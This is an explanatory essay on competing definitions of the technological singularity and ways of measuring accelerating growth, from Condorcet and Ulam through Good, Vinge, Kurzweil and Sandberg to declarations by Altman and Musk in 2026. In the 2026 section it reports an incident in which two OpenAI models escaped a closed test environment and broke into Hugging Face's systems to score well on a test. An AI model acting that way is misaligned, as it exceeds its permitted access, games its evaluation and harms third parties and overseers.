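# Definitions of the technological singularity and ways to measure accelerating knowledge growth

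## The origin of the idea and the basic shapes of growth

A technological singularity is a proposed turning point in technological progress, after which human life would no longer continue in its familiar form. Writers disagree about its cause and what it would consist of. Some mean that progress keeps speeding up, some that machines improve themselves past human level, some that the future becomes impossible to foresee, and a few that a measurable quantity approaches infinity at a particular date. Most versions rely on the claim that something, whether the ability of AI systems or the knowledge a whole society holds, is growing faster and faster. Checking such a claim requires knowing which quantity is growing and what shape its growth has.

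### Von Neumann's remark and its forerunners

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a long memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, written after his death in February 1957 by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the ways familiar to them. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and does not say when it took place or which of the two men chose the word. Ulam does not put the remark in quotation marks, although he does so for another of von Neumann's remarks earlier in the same paragraph. Later accounts are more definite. Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First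 Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, says von Neumann claimed that progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity", but Ulam did not use the word "mathematical".

The idea that progress feeds on itself is much older than the term "singularity". The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet put it at the centre of a history of the human mind that he wrote in hiding during the Reign of Terror, shortly before his death in 1794. He argued that better science improves teaching and better teaching improves science, so that a typical student finishing school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Newton had. Prasad also credits him with the first mathematical model of an "intelligence explosion", a term Prasad uses broadly for accelerating knowledge that radically changes humanity. The model is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group judges a true-or-false question independently,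 and each is more likely than not to be right, then the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each individual is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. There is a feedback loop if better collective judgment also improves schooling and health, which in turn produce more people who judge better.

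Prasad calls the end point "Condorcet's singularity", which is a loose use of the word, because the theorem describes a probability that levels off and cannot exceed 1. Condorcet described the whole loop in words, but his mathematics covers only one step of it.

The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure the acceleration in *A Law of Acceleration* (Adams, 1904). He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same ratio to ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough for his purposes. He had no figures for earlier centuries, so he assumed a doubling every twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century and carried the same rate back to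 1400. The six decades for which he had some measurements show a steady rate of doubling, so his claim that doublings come closer together rests on the rates he assumed for earlier centuries.

Five years later, in an essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams (1909) calculated when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. He divided history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A "mechanical" phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An "electric" phase would take about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" one about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, the limit moved to about 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams among the forerunners whom most accounts of the singularity movement overlook.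 His scheme clearly resembles the singularity, since its intervals shrink as they approach a date. The calculation doesn't support either date, though, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, so if the rule is applied to months, the electric phase lasts 60 months and ends in 1905 instead of 1917.

### Why the word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value there would be infinite. A simple example is 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, the function grows from 1 to 10 to 100, and at zero it has no value. On a graph, the curve rises ever closer to a vertical line that it never touches, called a vertical asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "singularity" only in this mathematical sense. A growth formula has a finite-time singularity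 at a particular date if the quantity it describes grows past every finite level as that date approaches.

Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", a technical term for a wilder kind of singularity. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers comes as close as you like to every possible value, so you can infer almost nothing about its value from being near the point. A page later, Ulam describes von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. No such extension can pass through a singularity. If Ulam meant the term mathematically, his remark was as much about the limits of foresight as about runaway growth, though he may have meant only "fundamental" by "essential". I. J. Good, who invented the "intelligence explosion", and the later popularisers Vernor Vinge and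 Ray Kurzweil took the idea in different directions again.

The word "singularity" also has an association from physics, where researchers often take an infinite value as a sign that a model has stopped applying and that something it leaves out must take over. Ord and Sandberg both warn against treating a property of a formula as a property of the world. Ord reads growth models as physicists read theirs, and doubts that anyone working on them expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg complains that the word has led people to assume that any technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and then to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

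An exponential curve has no vertical limit, because it is finite at every date. A second, very common mistake is to describe it as if it had one. Fisher and Severini, for example, explain the borrowed term as the point at which exponential progress approaches something resembling a vertical limit. A curve that grows without bound as it approaches a fixed date is of a different kind, and the two are easy to tell apart once the terms are defined.

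### The shapes of growth

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, such as 4% a year. Its doubling time is how long it would take to double at its current growth rate, which is a little under eighteen years at 4% a year.

Write A for the quantity and dA/dt for the speed at which it is rising at a given moment. Ord begins from an equation that economists often use:

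dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its own increase. With r = 0 there is no feedback, so A grows linearly, rising by the same amount every year. Its growth rate falls steadily because that fixed amount is a shrinking share of the total. With r = 1 the increase is proportional to A, which gives exponential growth, with a constant growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time. Values of r between 0 and 1 give curves in between. For example, r = ½ makes A grow as the square of time.

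When r is above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the speed at which A rises. The growth rate therefore increases with A, which produces hyperbolic growth, where A reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose k = 0.1 and A starts at 1.

| Years elapsed | Linear: dA/dt = 0.1 | Exponential: dA/dt = 0.1A | Hyperbolic: dA/dt = 0.1A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
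| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three curves start at the same speed and are still fairly close together after five years. The exponential doubles every seven years, or slightly less. The hyperbola takes five years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year ten. The last column uses the formula A = 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. A grows without limit as t approaches 10 because the denominator approaches zero.

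The wider term "super-exponential" covers any growth that eventually outpaces every exponential because its growth rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential, and so is doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Ord uses doubly exponential growth to show that a quantity can outpace every exponential and still be finite on every date.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Ord gets it by subtracting a small term from the exponential equation to slow growth, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. With the same k of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100, A is 2.67 after ten years, against 2.72 for the pure exponential. You would need very good data to notice the difference. After 46 years the logistic curve has reached about 50 and is growing fastest, while the exponential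 is near 100. After a century the logistic curve has nearly levelled off at 99.6, and the exponential has passed 22,000. Sandberg applies this shape to knowledge, assuming that there are only finitely many useful facts to find in nature and that the remaining ones get harder to find as more become known.

A ceiling can stop hyperbolic growth just as it can stop exponential growth. Ord thinks a hyperbolic formula can still be useful if it fits a large part of the growth better than equally simple alternatives do, even though it must fail before the date at which it reaches infinity. This seems right, and it also means that a good fit so far is no evidence that growth will become infinite.

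Graphs of growth often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A straight rising line on such a plot means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate. Linear growth bends towards the horizontal, while a logistic curve starts nearly straight and then flattens. Super-exponential growth eventually bends upwards. The hyperbola in the table takes nine years to climb the first tenfold step, 0.9 of a year for the second and 0.09 for the third, whereas the exponential takes 23 years for each. On an ordinary axis, nearly everything that grows by a constant percentage looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge, which is an effect of the scale and not evidence of an approaching singularity.

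### Knowledge as a stock, and three claims about its growth

A society's stock of knowledge is everything it knows at a given time, and the yearly increase is what it adds in a year. Condorcet already thought in these terms in *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, where he proposed to measure how far a science had advanced by the number of truths that had been discovered in it. He distinguished this from a nation's progress in that science, which depended first on how many of its people knew the leading truths. Truths are hard to count, however, because they have no standard unit, so the theory of gravitation could count as one truth or several thousand.

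Nobody can count knowledge directly, so people use proxies, which are countable things that stand in for it, such as papers or patents. Adams used coal output as a proxy for the whole advance of civilisation. It was a loose proxy, because a country can burn more coal by sending more miners underground without learning anything new. His figure was also a yearly output rather than an accumulated total, and this difference matters whenever someone uses a count of this year's papers to draw a conclusion about everything known.

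Economists often treat growth in total factor productivity as a rough sign of better technology. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital used do not explain. If output rises by 3% in a year and extra labour and capital account for 2%, economists assign the remaining 1% to total factor productivity.

Whatever the proxy, "growing" and "accelerating" are separate claims. Suppose a society holds 1,000 results and adds 100 every year. After ten years its knowledge has doubled to 2,000 results, but growth has not accelerated in any sense, because the yearly increase is still 100 and the growth rate has halved from 10% to 5%. Now suppose the society adds 100 results in the first year and raises that number by 5 each year. After ten years it holds 2,225 results and is about to add 150 more. Knowledge can then correctly be described as accelerating,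 because the yearly increase is 50% larger than at the start, and its growth as slowing, because the growth rate has dropped from 10% to 6.7%.

Exponential growth meets only the weaker of the two meanings of acceleration, because the yearly increase keeps rising while the growth rate stays constant. During the first half of a logistic curve's climb, the yearly increase rises while the growth rate falls. Hyperbolic growth meets the stronger meaning, because its growth rate also keeps rising.

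## Competing definitions of the singularity

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and puts most of the discussion into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Many writers use several meanings at once, and he notes that even the Vernor Vinge essay that popularized the term does so. The meanings are worth separating because a claim that is true under one can be false under the others.

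### Accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes the singularity as a coming period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to both biology and technology. Under this law, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but a new one takes over. Fisher and Severini describe the outcome as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before, which together produce smooth overall growth.

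Kurzweil also predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The law alone cannot produce either date, because a doubly exponential curve has no point where the kind of growth changes. To get 2045, you have to choose a level and find when the curve reaches it, and a lower level would give an earlier year. Kurzweil chose the level at which the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

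Defining the singularity as accelerating change describes a trend, and any date given for it is a choice. This is the easiest of the three main definitions to measure, once someone specifies what is supposed to accelerate. An irreversible transformation of human life has no unit of measurement, and people could argue that the printing press already caused one.

### The intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first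 ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument has a gap, because a machine that could design a better one might never do so, or each further improvement might be harder than the last.

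The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into explicit premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

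It follows that there will be AI++. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a catastrophe, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. *The singularity*, a university lecture by the philosopher Jeff Speaks (2018), similarly separates the question of whether AI will exist, barring catastrophes, from the question of whether a singularity would follow if it did.

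Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Chalmers supports it with the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than its designer, then after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as capable as the first. But if the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the starting point. Machines improve machines in both cases, but they leave people far behind only in the first. In a later monograph, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accordingly treats Good's idea as a question about the growth rates that come from reinvesting cognitive ability.

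The premises also don't specify how much calendar time each generation takes. If every generation takes one year, a gain of 10% per generation is exponential growth at 10% a year. Growth becomes super-exponential if the generation time keeps shrinking, which is why Chalmers discusses a "speed explosion" separately. Fisher and Severini would add a "competition explosion", because Vinge had already argued that rivals would never refrain from building such machines.

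An intelligence explosion is a process, and neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's includes a start date for it. Measuring it means finding out how much of the design work AI systems do and whether each round of design makes the next one easier. People can at least estimate both, although intelligence has no agreed unit.

### The horizon beyond which prediction fails

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its best-known definition at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought could happen in four ways: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers,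 and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's definition requires superhuman intelligence. He thought von Neumann had been talking only about normal progress, which by itself would bring more technical riches than anyone could absorb. Vinge distinguished a mind that is faster than ours from one that is different in kind, and doubted that running a dog's mind for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Prediction fails mainly because of the second kind of mind. If machines thought as we do, only faster, we could still reason about what they would do with the extra time.

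Vernor Vinge listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He expected that if the singularity was not coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work.

Whether an event is unpredictable depends on the forecaster as well as on the world, since one person may be able to predict what another cannot. One partial test is to score forecasts made one year ahead and see whether they get worse over time, but bad scores could also mean that the forecasters were bad. The unpredictability also cannot be total, since Vinge predicts that progress will be much more rapid after the singularity.

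### Why the three main meanings conflict

Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay that these three schools do not describe the same event, though people often treat them as if they do. He wrote it for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded to work on the safety of advanced AI. The essay attributed a core claim and a strong claim to each school.

The core claims are compatible. One is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change accelerates. Another is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future much stranger than new gadgets would. The third is that smarter minds can then make themselves smarter still.

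The strong versions of accelerating change, the horizon and the intelligence explosion contradict one another. Under accelerating change, technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Under the horizon, nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. Under the intelligence explosion, progress jumps from the speed of human brains to the speed of machines and no longer follows the old curve. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the horizon by predicting what happens after superhuman AI arrives, and the intelligence explosion by assuming that progress continues at its old pace.

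This objection applies to Kurzweil because he expects superhuman machines well before 2045 but extends the same curve past their arrival. He can reply that the curve already includes the effect of better tools, but then he has to explain why a change in who does the inventing doesn't alter the curve.

### The other six meanings

The rest of Sandberg's list is less familiar. The economist William Nordhaus has since tested another version, a sharp acceleration of economic growth. The verdicts in the last two columns are based on Sandberg's short descriptions, but he did not make them himself.

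| Meaning | What would make it true | Date, process or trend | Whether anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Process | Yes, one field at a time |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates an intelligence greater than human | Event with a date | Only with an agreed test of intelligence |
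| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | Event, possibly a long one | Not until someone describes the new form |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes how the system works | Event with a date | Mostly afterwards |
| Inflexion point | Growth changes from speeding up to slowing down | Date | Yes, once the slowdown has begun |
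| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time | Date | Not directly, because every measurement is finite |

Superintelligence can emerge without acceleration. Sandberg models a case in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If people stay at 100 on some scale and machines start at 60 and gain two points a year, the machines match them after twenty years. Observers may still be surprised, because they notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it.

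Phase transitions have precedents in biology, such as single cells combining into animals with a shared system of control. Sandberg regards the phase-transition model as largely qualitative, and the transition is undefined without a detailed account of the parts. Another definition places the singularity at the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where growth is fastest. Growth slows after that point, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep accelerating.

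Few people, if any, believe in infinite progress. Sandberg names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined infinite information at the final instant of a collapsing universe.

### Two attempts to settle on one definition

Amnon Eden, who ran a think tank on the singularity, concludes in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. He and his colleagues had left superintelligence out of their 2013 definition because they thought it was implied.

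The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to treat the next step as more important than earlier ones in cosmic history. Eden therefore considers him a critic of the singularity. However, Eden uses "discontinuity" variously for a turning point in history, the breakdown of IQ as a measure, and an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole beyond which outside observers can see nothing. He also lets it last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, a definition so broad that the industrial revolution would count.

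Eden adds that "singularity" refers to two different scenarios. In one, people create superintelligent machines, which could threaten human existence. In the other, people merge with technology and become superintelligent themselves, and most accounts of that scenario are utopian. You would learn little about the second scenario by measuring machine intelligence alone.

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) set three conditions for the singularity: someone must achieve a general AI, it must be possible to copy it, and its existence must become visible. They consider copying assured because von Neumann showed that machines can reproduce themselves, and visibility assured because nobody could keep such an AI secret. On their account, the singularity therefore depends only on whether general AI is achievable.

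Lara and colleagues chose nine abilities, including learning, creativity and taking the initiative, and seven milestones, from Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 to the poker program Libratus in 2017. They graded how strongly each milestone supported each ability and combined the grades with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Each ability started at 50%, or even odds. A milestone graded 75% multiplies the odds by three, so the first raises the probability to 75% and a second raises it to 90%. The nine final figures averaged 83%, which Lara and colleagues present as the probability that general AI will come about. They say explicitly that this figure doesn't imply a date.

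The average doesn't support that conclusion. If a general AI needs all nine abilities, the chance of getting them all can't be higher than the chance of getting the least likely one. Two of the nine stayed at 50% in their results, so the chance of getting all nine is at most 50%. If the nine were independent, it would be about 14%. The method also can't lower the odds, because its lowest grade is 50%, which leaves them unchanged. The three conditions, "achieved, copied and public", are still useful as a definition because people could check them if they agreed on what a general AI is.

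### Four invented worlds

Imagined cases show where the definitions come apart.

- **Steady progress.** Technology improves by 4% a year for ever through ordinary human research, and nothing smarter than people ever appears.
- **The locked room.** A laboratory secretly builds a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual task, and never uses it. Elsewhere, technology improves by the same amount each year.
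- **The reliable forecast.** Companies openly sell machines that design better machines, at an ever faster pace, and people fall far behind. Forecasters correctly predict each decade in advance.
- **The plateau.** Machines on public sale go from human level to far beyond it in two years, which throws every forecast into confusion. Then they reach a physical limit and improve no further.

| Definition | Steady progress | Locked room | Reliable forecast | Plateau |
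|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change, at least exponential | Yes, always | No | Yes | For two years |
| Emergence of superintelligence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Models must be discarded | No | No | No | Yes |
| Eden's three together | No | No | Depends on "discontinuity" | Yes |
| General AI achieved, copied and public | No | No | Yes | Yes |
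| Inflexion point | No | No | Not so far | Yes |

Ordinary exponential growth has no turning point, so if it were enough to define the singularity, the year 3000 would qualify no more than the year 1800. Kurzweil avoids this problem by adding a threshold, which alone determines the date.

In the locked-room case, a superhuman mind exists but has no effects outside the room. Good's ultraintelligent machine has been built, but the intelligence explosion he predicted has not followed. Chalmers's argument still holds because it allows for defeaters, and the decision not to use the machine is one. Vinge's position is unclear. He calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity, and it exists in this world, but he also describes the singularity as a point where old models must be discarded, and nobody outside the laboratory has to discard any.

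Kurzweil's strong claim requires something like the world of the reliable forecast, where Good is right and Vinge is wrong. Vinge's definition fits the plateau better, at least for the first two years. After that, forecasting might become easier than it had been for centuries, because technology would have stopped changing. None of the four worlds contains infinite progress, but an intelligence explosion need not last forever to count as one, and Yudkowsky's strong claim already assumes that it will reach physical limits.

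### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* published on 25 July 2026. "This is the moment," he said. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to do well on the test.

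News outlets explained Altman's use of "singularity" in different ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined it as technology that can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Fortune*, described it as AI surpassing humans. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* described a threshold beyond which people cannot predict how the technology will advance. According to Küstür (2026), in the Turkish report *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, Altman meant a quiet transformation rather than the sudden break of science fiction. This matches his June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he expected the change to arrive gradually as each new ability became routine.

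Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has used the word more often. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of January he saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in a social network for AI agents. In July he wrote that we were in the singularity. *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a stronger post from 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum thread, quotes a news item according to which Musk also welcomed people to the singularity that day because of a claimed improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. Safer cars would not meet any definition on Sandberg's list except perhaps self-improving technology.

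Both men are right under some definitions. Technology is accelerating in the weak sense if any important part of it grows exponentially, and better tools do help people make better tools. But this was also true decades ago. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools dates back to flint, and in computing to compilers. He did accept that the point at which AI produces most of the improvement in AI is "slowly arriving", and gave the example of OpenAI using AI agents to rewrite its data-centre networking software. Altman's statement is plausible and can be checked if it means that this stronger feedback loop has started, which is close to how ABC read it.

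Other definitions make the statements false as of December 2026. Musk's November post is a claim about superintelligence, and Good's test requires a machine far better than the best person at every intellectual activity. AI now passes part of that test. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) bases his case on six days in November. In that time, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for well over a century, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart. The neuroscientist Anil Seth had granted months earlier that AI was very good at coding and mathematical proofs. More proofs do not answer his objection, which was that a singularity has to involve being good at everything. He named common sense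 and action in the physical world as weak points.

Even people who expect superintelligence very soon generally think it hasn't arrived yet. Three days before Musk's post, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought it might arrive as early as 2027. Musk could be using a lower standard, under which a machine counts as superintelligent if it beats people at many important tasks. He has a good case by that standard, but he didn't say what standard he was using.

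Neither Eden's formula nor the superintelligence definition has been met. Kurzweil's singularity has not happened either, since people have not merged with machines. A definition that requires infinite progress is not met on any date. The conditions set by Lara and colleagues are a closer case. Companies can copy today's leading models at will, and the whole world knows about them, so whether the conditions are met depends entirely on whether those models count as general AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus says they do not. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that a general AI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, writing legal briefs with no invented cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

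Vinge's horizon is harder to apply. Surprises have been frequent, but people still make detailed forecasts. Altman made one in the same interview when he said the results would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", and he would have no grounds for saying so if his models of the future had stopped working. If the test is loss of control instead, the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's definition of a singularity also requires AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself.

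Nobody can yet test the inflexion-point definition, because the inflexion shows up only after growth starts to slow. Nor can anyone test the phase-transition definition until someone says what the new form of organisation is. Altman's gentle version is also hard to test. If the singularity can begin while daily life looks normal, every new ability can count as a sign of it, and it is hard to name an observation in July 2026 that would have counted against it. Seth thinks we will recognise a singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it.

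### Whether to drop the word

Sandberg reported that some critics wanted to abandon the term because people conflate its meanings. The declarations of 2026 have strengthened their case, since a word that lets speakers announce something momentous without committing to any particular fact is a poor tool for argument. Marcus writes in the subtitle of *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody even knows what the word means, and he complains in the essay that Altman's 2025 blog post never defines it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him making the same objection to all the chief executives who have announced it.

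Some researchers had stopped using the word "singularity" much earlier for a different reason, its religious overtones. Fisher and Severini argue that many of them kept its assumptions, including the belief that technology has a direction and that advanced AI must transform society. Changing the vocabulary can make such assumptions harder to notice.

The obvious replacements for "singularity", such as "intelligence explosion", also need definitions. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith uses the term for AI that becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after passing a threshold, but Good never specified a speed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the term further, according to whether AI has to improve only software, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production. These types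 would unfold at different speeds, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. Dropping "singularity" would therefore not end the confusion, and it would make it harder for readers to find the writing since Vinge's 1993 essay that uses the older word.

It helps to split the claim into parts. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) does this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, without using the word "singularity". He separates three views: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Each view combines a direction with a speed, so you can agree about where AI is heading and still think the forecast is far too fast. People can be just as precise while using the word "singularity" if they say which definition they mean.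 They may still disagree, but their dispute will be about the state of AI rather than the meaning of a word. In van Rooyen (2026), *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, two South African experts accept the same test and reach different verdicts on Altman's claim.

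## Whether AI capability or society's knowledge is meant to accelerate

Writers who agree on a definition of the singularity can still disagree about whose abilities are growing. Some mean the abilities of machines, as in Good's intelligence explosion, which could happen even if people learned nothing from the machines. Others mean what a whole civilisation knows and can do, including its people, libraries, laboratories and tools. Both AI and better schools can add to that total. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. For example, benchmark scores measure a machine's abilities and can rise before society uses the machine enough to affect national productivity.

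### A model of collective acceleration

Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explains in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* how a civilisation could accelerate without any of its members becoming cleverer. He borrows the idea from insects such as wasps, which build a nest without an overall plan because each wasp adds cells to whatever the others have left. Wikipedia articles grow in a similar way. When he wrote in 2007, a few dozen people had worked on the typical article, and they had generally never met.

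This indirect cooperation is called stigmergy. It speeds up discovery because everyone else can use and improve a solution that one person leaves in a shared medium, such as a library or the web. Everyone also gains from a better medium, so people put some of their effort into improving it, which helps later solutions spread faster.

For the mathematics, Heylighen takes two equations from Korotayev and colleagues, who used them to explain the growth of world population:

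dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, population grows towards a ceiling of bT, the number of people that current technology can support. This is logistic growth, except that better technology keeps raising the ceiling. In the second equation, technology improves faster when there is more technology to build on and more people to make discoveries.

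If the population stayed constant, the second equation would give exponential growth in technology at a rate of cN. If a certain number of people improve technology by 1% a year, twice as many would improve it by 2% a year, and its doubling time would fall from about 70 years to 35. Better technology then supports more people, who raise the growth rate again. As long as population keeps pace with its ceiling, N is a fixed multiple of T, so the second equation takes the form dT/dt = kT², which describes hyperbolic growth.

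So the super-exponential growth comes entirely from the growing number of people. Heylighen accepts that the population model broke down after 1962, when families began to shrink. He suggests that the feedback has moved from the number of people to their "human potential", because healthier and better-educated people each innovate more. This could keep growth hyperbolic, but only if potential per person keeps rising along with technology, and he concedes that potential is hard to quantify. He still extrapolates to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the emergence of a "global brain" of people and the networks connecting them.

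The equations also leave out the time it takes to find a result, check it and learn how it works, so they treat all existing technology as immediately available to everyone.

### AI as a source of discoveries

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, connects the acceleration of AI capability with that of society's knowledge. Erden defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come so quickly that they change the human condition within a lifetime. AI matters here mainly because it could make the breakthroughs itself, so a machine that outscored everyone on tests but discovered nothing would not bring about this kind of singularity.

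Erden describes the process as a cycle. An AI system with a better model of its surroundings can act more effectively in them, and may alter them to suit its goals, much as people make tools. Both abilities help it gather information, which improves the model further. For example, to learn about a distant place, the system has to find or build transport. In Heylighen's terms, N would now include AI systems that do research as well as people, and companies can copy software much faster than families can raise children. The growth in numbers that drove the hyperbola until 1962 could then resume.

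In 2025 Erden thought that AI of the existing kind could not play this part. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on something new, and Erden argued that no model could learn from data missing from its training set, which would be a serious barrier to expanding knowledge. By the autumn of 2026, AI was proving hundreds of new theorems, so the barrier has not held in mathematics, where reasoning alone can settle a question. These proofs are much weaker evidence about the parts of the cycle in which a system has to collect information.

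### One technology and a whole civilisation

The geneticist Alexei Sharov and the theoretical biologist Richard Gordon argue in *Life Before Earth* (2013) that fast growth in a technology does not mean civilisation is advancing fast. They compare growth in "functional complexity", which for a civilisation means roughly the range of things it can do. They put the doubling time of computing and similar technologies at about one year, but the number of scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents about every 25. At these rates, the technologies would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, publications by 59% and patents by 32%.

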